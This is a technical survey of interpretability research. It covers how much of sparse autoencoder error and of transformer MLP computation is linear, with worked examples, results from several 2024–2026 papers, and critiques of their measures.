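The R² of the prediction ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for wider dictionaries and higher L0. These figures are averages over the coordinates of the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such an average ignores how much each coordinate varies, so an R² of 50% need not mean that half of the total squared error is linear.

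Engels and colleagues also expressed the nonlinear error as a fraction of the activation's variance, called the nonlinear FVU. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear FVU hardly changed with dictionary width at a fixed L0, but it fell as L0 rose. In other layers it also fell somewhat with width, though those layers have fewer SAEs to compare.

For layer 20 and an L0 near 60, the fitted formula for total FVU is 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317), where n is the number of features. This gives 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for about a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.155, the linear part shrinks to 0.064 at a million features, and its share of the error falls from 50% to 29%. The R² can therefore fall with width even if the nonlinear error does not grow.

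### The activation cancels out

The best linear prediction of a difference is the difference of the best linear predictions, and the best prediction of x from x is x itself. Therefore

e − Lin[e] = (x − SAE(x)) − (x − Lin[SAE(x)]) = −(SAE(x) − Lin[SAE(x)]).

The activation cancels, leaving the negative of the nonlinear residue of the SAE's output. The nonlinear FVU is the variance of this residue divided by the variance of x, so it measures how far the SAE departs from a linear map on these activations.

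An SAE that copied x would have a nonlinear FVU of zero. So would a useless SAE that gave the same output for every input, because its error would be x minus a constant, which is linear in x.

A one-dimensional example covers the cases in between. Let x be a standard Gaussian variable, and suppose an SAE has two features with directions +1 and −1 and a JumpReLU threshold θ. Its output is x when |x| > θ and 0 otherwise. If the SAE keeps a fraction m of the variance, the total FVU is 1 − m. The best linear prediction of the output from x is mx, so the nonlinear FVU is m − m² = m(1 − m).

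| Threshold θ | A feature is active on | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 3% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.199 | 0.159 | 20% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.739 | 0.193 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.971 | 0.028 | 97% |

The nonlinear FVU is about 0.03 both for an SAE that reconstructs x almost perfectly and for one that almost never activates. The activation and the two directions are the same in every row, so all the differences come from the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5 raises L0 and reduces the nonlinear FVU. Engels and colleagues also found lower nonlinear FVU in real SAEs with higher L0.

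### Some of the error has to be linear

In the table, the linear share of the error always equals the total FVU. For a real SAE, the linear share is at least the total FVU if multiplying the reconstruction by a constant would not improve it. The error is then uncorrelated with the reconstruction.

To see why, call the total FVU f and subtract the mean from each variable. Since the activation x is the reconstruction plus the error, the average dot product of the error with x equals the error's mean square, which is f times the variance of x. The linear prediction f · x therefore explains a fraction f of the error's variance. The best linear prediction explains at least as much, so the nonlinear FVU cannot exceed f(1 − f).

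O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, checked the condition for Gemma Scope SAEs and found that the best multiplier was close to 1. So the error of an SAE with a total FVU of 0.31 must be at least 31% linear, and the measured share is about 50%. At a million features the minimum is 22%, compared with the 29% estimated above. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that much of the linear predictability follows from the size of the error and need not be evidence of missing features. The size of the error does not explain all of it. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the predicted error and x, so their fitted matrix does more than rescale the activation.

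The limit also affects their extrapolation. The fitted total FVU levels off at 0.186, above the nonlinear part of about 0.155, and they concluded from this gap that some linear error would remain even in very wide SAEs. But any SAE with a total FVU of 0.186 must have a linear error of at least 0.186² = 0.035, which is about the size of the gap.

Engels and colleagues also ran a simulation with artificial activations, which they built as sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. They imitated an SAE by leaving some of the features out of the sum, so the error consisted entirely of missing linear features. The unexplained variance followed a parabola as they removed more features, with its peak in the middle, although they had expected no nonlinear part. With 25 features per dimension, the missing features occupy the same dimensions as the others, and no matrix can separate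 the two groups. If the remaining features hold a fraction m of the variance, the best linear prediction of their sum is roughly mx. This gives a nonlinear FVU of m(1 − m), which explains the parabola.

Superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) can produce a large nonlinear error on its own, so such an error is not evidence of nonlinear features.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the split with SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. Their error was less linearly predictable, and their nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs capture more of the linear structure and leave a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder.

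The total error is smaller, but the nonlinear FVU is a fraction of the activation's variance, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error is larger relative to that variance too. The identity implies that the medical SAEs are more nonlinear functions of the activation than Gemma Scope's, but not that the network represents medical concepts less linearly. A smaller total error also lowers the minimum linear share, which makes the lower R² less surprising.

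### What the other tests support

Engels and colleagues modelled the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can describe. In this model, the SAE's error comes from features missing from the dictionary, the dense part, and errors that the SAE introduces in the features it has learned. They proposed that the linear error comes mostly from the missing features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE.

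This proposal fits the identity better than the idea of nonlinear structure in the network does. But the word "introduced" suggests a mistake, and the simulation with random directions has a nonlinear error even though the features it keeps contain no mistakes. Engels and colleagues allow for this by treating the nonlinear part as an upper bound on the introduced error, unless the missing features occupy a subspace that no other features share.

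In a more realistic simulation, they used an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passed them through the same SAE again, so that they knew every feature. They then masked some features and added noise, either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of the introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output. The method can therefore separate the sources when the features are arranged like those of a trained SAE. It is uncertain whether the network's unknown features are arranged that way.

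To test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind, they took an SAE in which the two were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Features from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, as measured by how well a language model could predict where a feature is active from a written description of it.

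These differences are real but modest, and one of them is hard to interpret. The nonlinear error is what remains after subtracting SAE(x) from a linear function of x, so it contains the original SAE's directions with sparse coefficients. The new SAE may have relearned some of those directions, which would make the nonlinear error look more like a sum of unlearned features than it is.

Another test used the squared length of a vector. Suppose two perpendicular features have directions d₁ and d₂, and strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are on. The squared length of the activation is 4 with only the first feature on, 9 with only the second and 13 with both. The dot product of the activation with the linear readout 2d₁ + 3d₂ gives the same three numbers. But if the activation is Gaussian with mean zero, no linear readout can predict its squared length at all, because a quadratic function has no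 linear part under a symmetric distribution.

A high R² on this test is therefore a sign of sparse, skewed feature strengths. The squared length of x was almost perfectly predictable from x, and the squared length of the SAE's error was predictable with an R² between 70% and 95%. The R² was lower for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which supports the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. Wide SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones.

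The strongest evidence that the nonlinear error matters comes from substituting vectors into the running model. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. By the identity, the reconstruction plus the nonlinear error is Lin[SAE(x)], so one of these substitutions gave the model a linear function of its own activation. The result holds wherever the nonlinear error comes from. The distortion that the SAE's thresholds add reduces accuracy about as much as a linear error of the same size.

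Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They used gradient pursuit, a search procedure, to look for better feature strengths for each activation while keeping the dictionary and the number of active features fixed. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They took the small change as a measure of how much the encoder contributes. But the improved strengths are still a nonlinear function of x, so even an ideal sparse encoder could have a large nonlinear FVU.

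Finally, they tried to predict the nonlinear error from SAE reconstructions. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of it, but they call this somewhat misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction. The same regression has an R² of 20% in the one-dimensional example at θ = 1, which supports their caution. Reconstructions of earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14%. This result is less circular, although those reconstructions also come from SAEs with thresholds.

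### Why the total error levels off

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that SAE error follows a power law in dictionary width plus a constant. They suspected that activations contain a part with little structure, such as Gaussian noise. When they trained SAEs on Gaussian data, the exponent was about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Leaving the constant aside, doubling the dictionary would reduce the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. Error from a noise-like part would therefore look almost constant as the dictionary grows.

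A related explanation is that the sparsity penalty suppresses variation spread thinly over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove that this can happen even if the dictionary contains every direction needed, because the strength along each direction is too small to outweigh its penalty. In the linear–nonlinear split, this loss would count mostly as linear error, as in the last row of the table.

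Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the cause in the shape of the set of activations. They treated the activations at a layer as points on a curved surface. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move along it. They fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. For blocks of layers left out of the fit, intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted how quickly error falls as SAE width increases, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse.

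Dimension and curvature vary together in real networks, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. For the error of the widest SAE, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

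The evidence for a true floor in Gemma is weaker. Only three layers in each model have enough dictionary widths to estimate one. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature have higher floors, but three layers can be ranked in only six ways, so a match in both models would happen by chance one time in 36. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are also the furthest from fully trained, which could make the error level off too early.

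Curvature alone doesn't force a permanent floor on an SAE's error, because a sufficiently wide dictionary could contain a direction for every point. For activations on a circle, an SAE that uses one feature per activation and spaces its directions evenly has an FVU of 0.050 with 8 directions, 0.013 with 16 and 0.003 with 32. This is a problem for Zaher and colleagues' argument that combinations of a few features are flat and so cannot follow a curved surface, even with an unlimited dictionary, though they leave the limit of infinite width open.

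Adding features can reduce an SAE's error extremely slowly in high dimensions. With one feature per activation, halving the distance to the nearest dictionary direction takes about 2 times as many features on a circle and about 1,000 times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. The nonlinear share of the error can be large even when two linear coordinates describe the activation completely. This happens on the circle, which lies in a plane, where 95% of the SAE's error is nonlinear with 8 directions.

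### Massive activations can hide the error

As with R², a few tokens with very long activation vectors can dominate the FVU. Many language models have such tokens because a few coordinates take very large values, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models and found that the first principal component alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers.

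An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so its total FVU is very low. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The nonlinear FVU cannot exceed the total FVU, so here it would be at most 0.0004, however badly the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation.

This problem probably doesn't affect the results of Engels and colleagues. Dropping only the first position of each text reduced the dominant direction's share in Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 3%, and Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200. For the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total, so anyone repeating the split on those SAEs should report both FVUs.

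Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1–5% in the other models. Engels and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse features. Such a channel is linear, so it contributes nothing to the nonlinear error.

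### Encoders that choose features one at a time

Because an ordinary SAE computes all its feature strengths at once, it can choose the wrong features if their directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and the activation is 4A + C = (4, 1). Its dot products with A, B and C are 4, 3.8 and 1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 that uses these dot products as strengths keeps A and B and misses C.

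Matching pursuit chooses one feature at a time. It first chooses A, with strength 4, and subtracts it, leaving (0, 1). The dot products with B and C are now 0.6 and 1, so it chooses C, and the reconstruction is exact. The activation in this example is a linear sum of features, but detecting C requires a nonlinear procedure because the second choice depends on the first.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built this procedure into an SAE called MP-SAE. They describe features like C as nonlinearly accessible, and suggest that such features could account for some of the error that ordinary SAEs leave. On four vision models, MP-SAE had a higher R² than other SAEs with the same number of active features. They call this indirect evidence that MP-SAE captures some of the missing features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*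 (2026) likewise argues that language models can pack features too densely for ordinary SAE encoders to detect. It proposes an encoder that revises its whole set of active features several times, so the number of steps does not depend on the number of features.

Better reconstruction does not prove that an encoder has found the network's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested MP-SAE on artificial activations built as linear sums of 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. MP-SAE used the overlaps between feature directions to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. A gain in R² on a real network could have the same cause.

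## How much of an MLP layer's computation is linear?

In three small language models, the best linear function of an MLP layer's input explains between 22% and 99.6% of the variance in the layer's output, and neighbouring layers can differ by more than 50 percentage points. Replacing the layer with this function can leave the model's performance almost unchanged or ruin it, and the variance explained is a poor predictor of which will happen.

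### Computing the kernels from the weights

Neuroscientists had to estimate kernels from recordings. For an MLP layer we know the weights, and if the input is Gaussian, we can calculate the low-order kernels without running the network on any data. Belrose and Rigg write the layer as

f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where g is the nonlinear function. Let uᵢ be the number that reaches hidden unit i before g acts on it. Stein's lemma, the identity that made the Wiener linear coefficient of x³ equal to its average slope, gives

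Cov(g(uᵢ), xⱼ) = E[g′(uᵢ)] · Cov(uᵢ, xⱼ).

A linear unit with slope E[g′(uᵢ)] would have the same covariance with each input coordinate as the nonlinear unit has. The best linear approximation of the layer therefore has the matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' average slopes. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the unit fires.

The second-order kernel depends in the same way on the average second derivative, which for ReLU is the probability density of uᵢ at the threshold.

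For example, take two independent standard Gaussian inputs and the layer

y = max(0, z) − max(0, x₁ − 1), with z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The units fire on 50% and 15.9% of inputs, so the linear part is 0.5z − 0.159x₁ = 0.141x₁ + 0.4x₂. The densities at the two thresholds are 0.399 and 0.242. Half of each density is the coefficient of the unit's quadratic term, so the quadratic part is

0.199(z² − 1) − 0.121(x₁² − 1) = −0.049(x₁² − 1) + 0.191x₁x₂ + 0.128(x₂² − 1).

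The linear part accounts for 64% of the output variance, the quadratic part for 27% and higher orders for the remaining 9%. The mean, the linear part and the quadratic part together form the layer's Wiener series up to order 2.

In a gated layer, each hidden unit multiplies g(u) by v, a second linear function of the input. Belrose and Rigg write v, and every other Gaussian factor in an average, as a multiple of u plus a remainder independent of u. This leaves only averages over the single variable u, which have known formulas or are easy to evaluate numerically.

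They applied the method to the handwritten-digit network mentioned earlier at different points in training. A quadratic explains over 95% of the trained network's output variance. The FVU of the linear approximation began rising sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic FVU hardly changed over the same period, so the computation the network added was largely quadratic.

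Both FVUs also fell during the first few hundred steps, as if the network were becoming simpler. This fall disappeared when Belrose and Rigg compared predicted probabilities instead of raw outputs, so it may depend on the measure.

They also used the linear approximation to attack the original network. The approximation depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing four of them from every test image lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. The network's nonlinear part evidently could not classify the digits without these directions. This result does not show that the network is linear, because quadratic terms can depend on the same directions.

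These results come from a single hidden layer and an easy task. Belrose and Rigg write that their approach alone can do little to interpret a layer that a quadratic fits poorly.

Deeper image classifiers have no such formulas. In *Agnostic eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Method Based on Volterra Series*, Contreras and Bocklitz instead train a surrogate to imitate a classifier's outputs and use it to mark the parts of an input that contributed most to a decision. The surrogate stacks three second-order Volterra layers, so it reaches order 8 with far fewer coefficients than a single series of that order. It does not separate the orders, because it ends with another nonlinear function, tanh.

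On spectra from six species of bacteria, the surrogate's mean error on test data was 1.25 for a convolutional network and 0.39 for a smaller transformer-based one. These errors are in logits, the scores a classifier compares to choose a class. In one example, Contreras and Bocklitz equate an error of 0.07 with 2.25%, which implies a logit of about 3, so an average error of 1.25 is large by comparison. They advise disregarding the explanation of any input on which the surrogate and the classifier differ too much.

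### Layers that are exactly quadratic

Another option is to train a network whose MLP layers need no approximation. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies bilinear layers, whose hidden units compute (w · x)(v · x). Without offsets, the layer's Volterra series has only second-order terms. We can read the kernel directly from the weights, and it describes the layer exactly for every input.

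For any chosen output direction, the kernel is a symmetric table Q. An eigendecomposition turns it into a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The eigenvectors vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and no products between different directions remain. For the product 4x₁x₂, the table has 0 on the diagonal and 2 off it, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and the sum of squares is (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)². The two squares cancel when only one input is present, and only the first remains when both are present and equal.

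Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features that promote negative words, and it promotes positive words such as "good". Its kernel has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative words alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation activates mainly the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. Together, the two eigenvectors approximate the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

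They chose this example by hand, but also tested many output features in three language models. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's strength with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only tokens on which the feature was active. Correlations were generally lower on the other tokens, so the result is better evidence of how strongly a feature responds than of when it responds.

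In another test, they trained an image classifier to output "true" if a picture resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. A detector that responds to both a pattern and its negative is like the squaring nerve cell, whose filter a linear fit cannot detect.

Bilinear language models reached the same loss as conventional ones in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data. But the method applies only to bilinear models, and it needs meaningful output directions, which in deep models usually come from an SAE. Pearce and colleagues add that the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which may make them hard to interpret when many matter.

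Even an exactly quadratic layer can be almost linear on the inputs it receives. If x has mean 3 and variance 1, x² is 95% linear, because the curve is nearly straight over the range where most inputs fall. We therefore have to measure a layer's linear share on real activations, since we can't infer it from the architecture.

### Linear surrogates in language models

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted a linear surrogate to every MLP layer of three language models. Each has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. The fits used about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with a fifth held out to measure R²:

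| Layer | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The averages are 0.57, 0.79 and 0.59. GPT-2 and Pythia differ even though both use GELU, so the activation function does not determine how linear a layer is. The two models also differ in how they encode positions and in whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel, so the comparison doesn't establish Whipp's further conclusion that linearity is learned rather than architectural.

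The pattern of R² across layers is similar on different texts. Values on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles correlated at 0.95 or more with those on Wikipedia. Individual values are less certain. For layer 10 of GPT-2, Whipp reports an R² of 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens and 0.43 in a five-way cross-validation.

The small sample also biases the scores downward. With 768 inputs and 12,000 tokens for fitting, errors in the fitted weights add roughly 7% to the unexplained variance, so the score of 0.22 at layer 8 of GPT-2 would be about 0.27 with unlimited data.

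Training the surrogate by gradient descent instead of solving for it exactly can cause a worse error. For layer 1 of GPT-2, a surrogate trained for 3,000 steps had an R² of 0.25, while the exact solution had an R² of 0.95. One output coordinate has about 100 times the median variance, and the inputs are so unevenly scaled that gradient descent needs about 50,000 steps.

The same uneven scaling makes some of the high scores misleading. At layer 2 of GPT-2, the surrogate explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the variance of the median output coordinate. Almost all of the score comes from one direction with very large values, just as massive activations hide SAE error. At layer 0 of Pythia, the surrogate explains 92% of the total variance and 89% for the median coordinate, so the layer is largely linear in most coordinates.

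Whipp also tried two layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and found an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07. The median coordinate had a negative R², which means the surrogate predicted it worse than a constant would. Least squares gives results like this when there are too few tokens for its 2,048 inputs, so this is weak evidence that larger models are less linear.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports figures for whole blocks of Mistral 7B, including attention, so we cannot compare them directly with the table. Salfati, who works at the compression company fraQtl, used each block's input to predict what the block adds to the activation. R² rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.45 in block 5, 0.58 in block 15, 0.64 in block 25 and 0.93 in the last. For GPT-2 small, it was about 0.95 in every block.

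These scores probably overstate linearity. Salfati divides the error by the output's mean square instead of its variance, so predicting the mean correctly raises the score. For a quantity with mean 3 and variance 1, always predicting 3 would score 0.9 by this measure and 0 by the usual one. The method section also describes fitting and scoring on the same 8,192 tokens. With that many tokens and Mistral's 4,096 inputs, an ordinary least-squares fit would explain about half the variance of pure noise. Salfati's fit includes a penalty that reduces this effect by an unknown amount.

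The MLP-only figures show no clear matching rise with depth. Pythia becomes more linear in its later layers, but llama-160m is most linear near its first and last layers, and GPT-2 is least linear in its middle layers.

Some studies report higher linearity because they predict the whole activation after a layer, which includes a copy of the activation before it. Suppose the activation before the layer has variance 100, and the MLP adds an uncorrelated output of variance 4. A linear prediction of the sum would explain 100/104, or 96%, of the variance, even if no linear function could predict any of the MLP's output.

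### What the surrogate leaves out

To test whether the nonlinear residue is quadratic, Whipp added 16 terms to each surrogate. Each term is the product of two learned linear functions of the input and feeds into all the outputs. Across the 36 layers, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was unrelated to the size of the residue.

Whipp interprets the rest as higher-order or distributed structure. Distributed structure can include quadratic structure, since a quadratic function of 768 inputs can contain 295,296 different products. If each of a layer's 3,072 hidden units contributed a small quadratic term, the layer could have a large quadratic share that 16 products barely reduce. For example, if that share were spread evenly over 768 squared projections, 16 of them would capture about 2% of it.

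Another of Whipp's comparisons is consistent with this. A replacement MLP with 768 hidden units, a quarter of the original, raised R² at layer 10 of GPT-2 only from 0.74 to 0.77. This replacement can produce terms of every order, so the low order of the 16 products cannot be the only reason they failed. Either the residue depends on many units, or the roughly 30,000 tokens were too few to learn it from.

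No published work appears to measure the linear, quadratic, cubic and higher shares of a trained language model's MLP layer. Whipp gives the linear share and a lower bound on the quadratic share.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, use an identity that could supply such shares without estimating any kernels. Draw two standard Gaussian inputs X and Y whose coordinates have correlation ρ, and average the product of the two outputs. The result is

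E[f(X)f(Y)] = V₀ + ρV₁ + ρ²V₂ + ρ³V₃ + …,

where V₀ is the squared mean and Vₖ is the variance due to order k. For ReLU, the series begins 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π), so V₁ is 0.25 and V₂ is 0.080. Dividing by the total variance of 0.341 gives the 73.3% and 23.3% found earlier for a unit with threshold zero. Repeating the measurement at several values of ρ would allow us to solve for the first few Vₖ.

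Haris and colleagues apply the idea to whole models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, to bound the combined weight of orders 15 and above. The bounds are small, but they do not separate the first 14 orders from one another. Applied to a single MLP layer, the method would describe the layer's response to Gaussian noise, not to text.

### Why a good fit can do great damage

R² measures how closely a surrogate matches a layer, but not how much the mismatch affects the model's predictions. To measure that effect, researchers usually replace the layer with the surrogate and compute the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average prediction loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

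Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single MLP layers with linear surrogates in six models. The table gives the rise in perplexity for the cheapest and the most expensive layer tested:

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without layer 0) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
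| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The 513% increase occurs at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B, while the increases at that model's middle layers are all below 4%. Among the Pythia models, the median increase gets smaller as the models get larger, which is evidence against treating the TinyLlama result as a trend.

Balogh and Whipp both find that replacing layers generally raises perplexity less in GPT-2 than in Pythia, even though Pythia-160M has the higher average R². Both also find a large rise from replacing layer 2 of Pythia-160M. Their results differ for layer 0 of that model, where Balogh reports a rise of 16.9% and Whipp a rise of 52 points. These would match only if Whipp's unmodified model had a perplexity above 300, far above the 45 that Balogh measured.

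The clearest mismatch between R² and the increase in perplexity is at layer 0 of llama-160m, where the surrogate has an R² of 0.96 but raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. Adding the 16 products improves R² by only 0.002 but reduces the increase to 43 points. By contrast, a surrogate at layer 10 of GPT-2 has an R² of 0.74 but raises perplexity by less than 5 points from a base of 64.

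This can happen because R² weights each direction by its variance, whereas the loss weights it by how sensitive later computation is to it. For small errors eᵢ that are unrelated to the slope of the loss, the average rise in loss is roughly

½ Σ sᵢ E[eᵢ²],

where sᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to errors in direction i. Suppose a layer's output has one direction with variance 99 and sensitivity 0.001, and another with variance 1 and sensitivity 0.2. A surrogate that captures the first perfectly and misses the second completely has an R² of 0.99 and raises the loss by 0.1, or perplexity by about 11%. A surrogate that captures the second perfectly and misses a fifth of the variance in the first has an R² of only 0.80, but raises perplexity by about 1%.

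Salfati tested the same idea by keeping only the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2's activations between blocks 3 and 8. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which preserved about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

A small rise in perplexity does not prove that a layer is nearly linear either, because almost any replacement does little damage if the layer has little effect on the predictions. One therefore needs to compare the surrogate with removing the layer. In the last block of Mistral 7B, Salfati found that skipping the MLP layer raised perplexity by 3.05 points and replacing its output with the average raised it by 4.51. Replacing the whole block, including attention, with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, so in this case the linear map did preserve something useful.

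The increase in loss also varies widely across tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear surrogate raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5%. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the surrogate and the original layer for each token. It sent 25–56% of tokens through the surrogate while reducing the model's performance by less than 1%.

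Choosing tokens at random would give much of this benefit. If replacing a layer on every token raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it on a random 40% of tokens should raise it by about 0.8%. The classifier did better than this estimate at layer 9, where perplexity fell by 0.10% with 35% of tokens going through the surrogate. But it was only slightly better than chance at predicting which individual tokens needed the original layer.

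Balogh also looked for tokens that always need the nonlinear computation, and found 221 candidates in one set of Wikipedia articles. But how much these tokens needed it there had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much they needed it in other articles. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity seems to depend mainly on its context.

### Replacing several layers at once

Measuring one layer at a time does not establish the suggestion in Balogh's title that about half of a model's nonlinearity is dispensable. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of MLP layers 10 to 13 with a linear map raises perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases compounded, replacing all four layers would raise it by about 10%. Balogh measured a 17.9% increase for all four on a different sample of text, and a 246% increase when replacing twelve middle layers at once.

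Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost performance. After replacing the four layers, Balogh trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, and its perplexity fell to 10.2% below that of the original. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful", but the original model had not received this extra training. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same computing budget reduced perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the fully linearised version after further training, so the linearised version's final perplexity was about 1.5% higher.

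A version that learned how to mix the surrogate with the original MLP at each of the four layers improved the most, by 17.3%. This supports the idea that some of the nonlinear computation is unnecessary, though this version could still use the original layers. All the fine-tuned results are for one model and one kind of text. The linearised model became 38.6% worse on passages from fiction, which Balogh attributes to its specialising in Wikipedia.

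Salfati reports a similar failure when replacing whole blocks with linear maps without fine-tuning. As five blocks were replaced one after another, the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. Salfati attributes this to the two effects described earlier: errors build up from block to block, and later blocks receive altered inputs.

### A linear path beside sparse features

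If part of an MLP layer is linear and part is not, a surrogate can have a component for each. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, do this with the skip transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

The first term is an ordinary transcoder, and W_skip is a full matrix that connects the input directly to the output. The two are trained together, so W_skip does not necessarily equal the best linear surrogate.

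A sparse dictionary represents a linear map inefficiently when the map uses many directions. Whipp found that the linear surrogate for layer 0 of Pythia-160M needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its R², whereas a transcoder with k = 32 sums only 32 directions on any token. The linear path can represent this map, so the features only need to fit the rest.

Paulo and colleagues compared plain and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 32,768 features. With 32 active features, the linear path reduced the increase in prediction loss from 1.23% to 0.73%. With 64, the increase fell from 1.46% to 0.59%. The plain transcoder should have improved with more active features but did worse, so the second comparison may exaggerate the gain. For larger models, they compared skip transcoders only with SAEs, so those results do not isolate the effect of the linear path.

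The skip transcoder's features were at least as easy to interpret, judged by how well a language model could use written descriptions of them to identify where they are active. But the skip matrix has almost 590,000 entries for Pythia-160M, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

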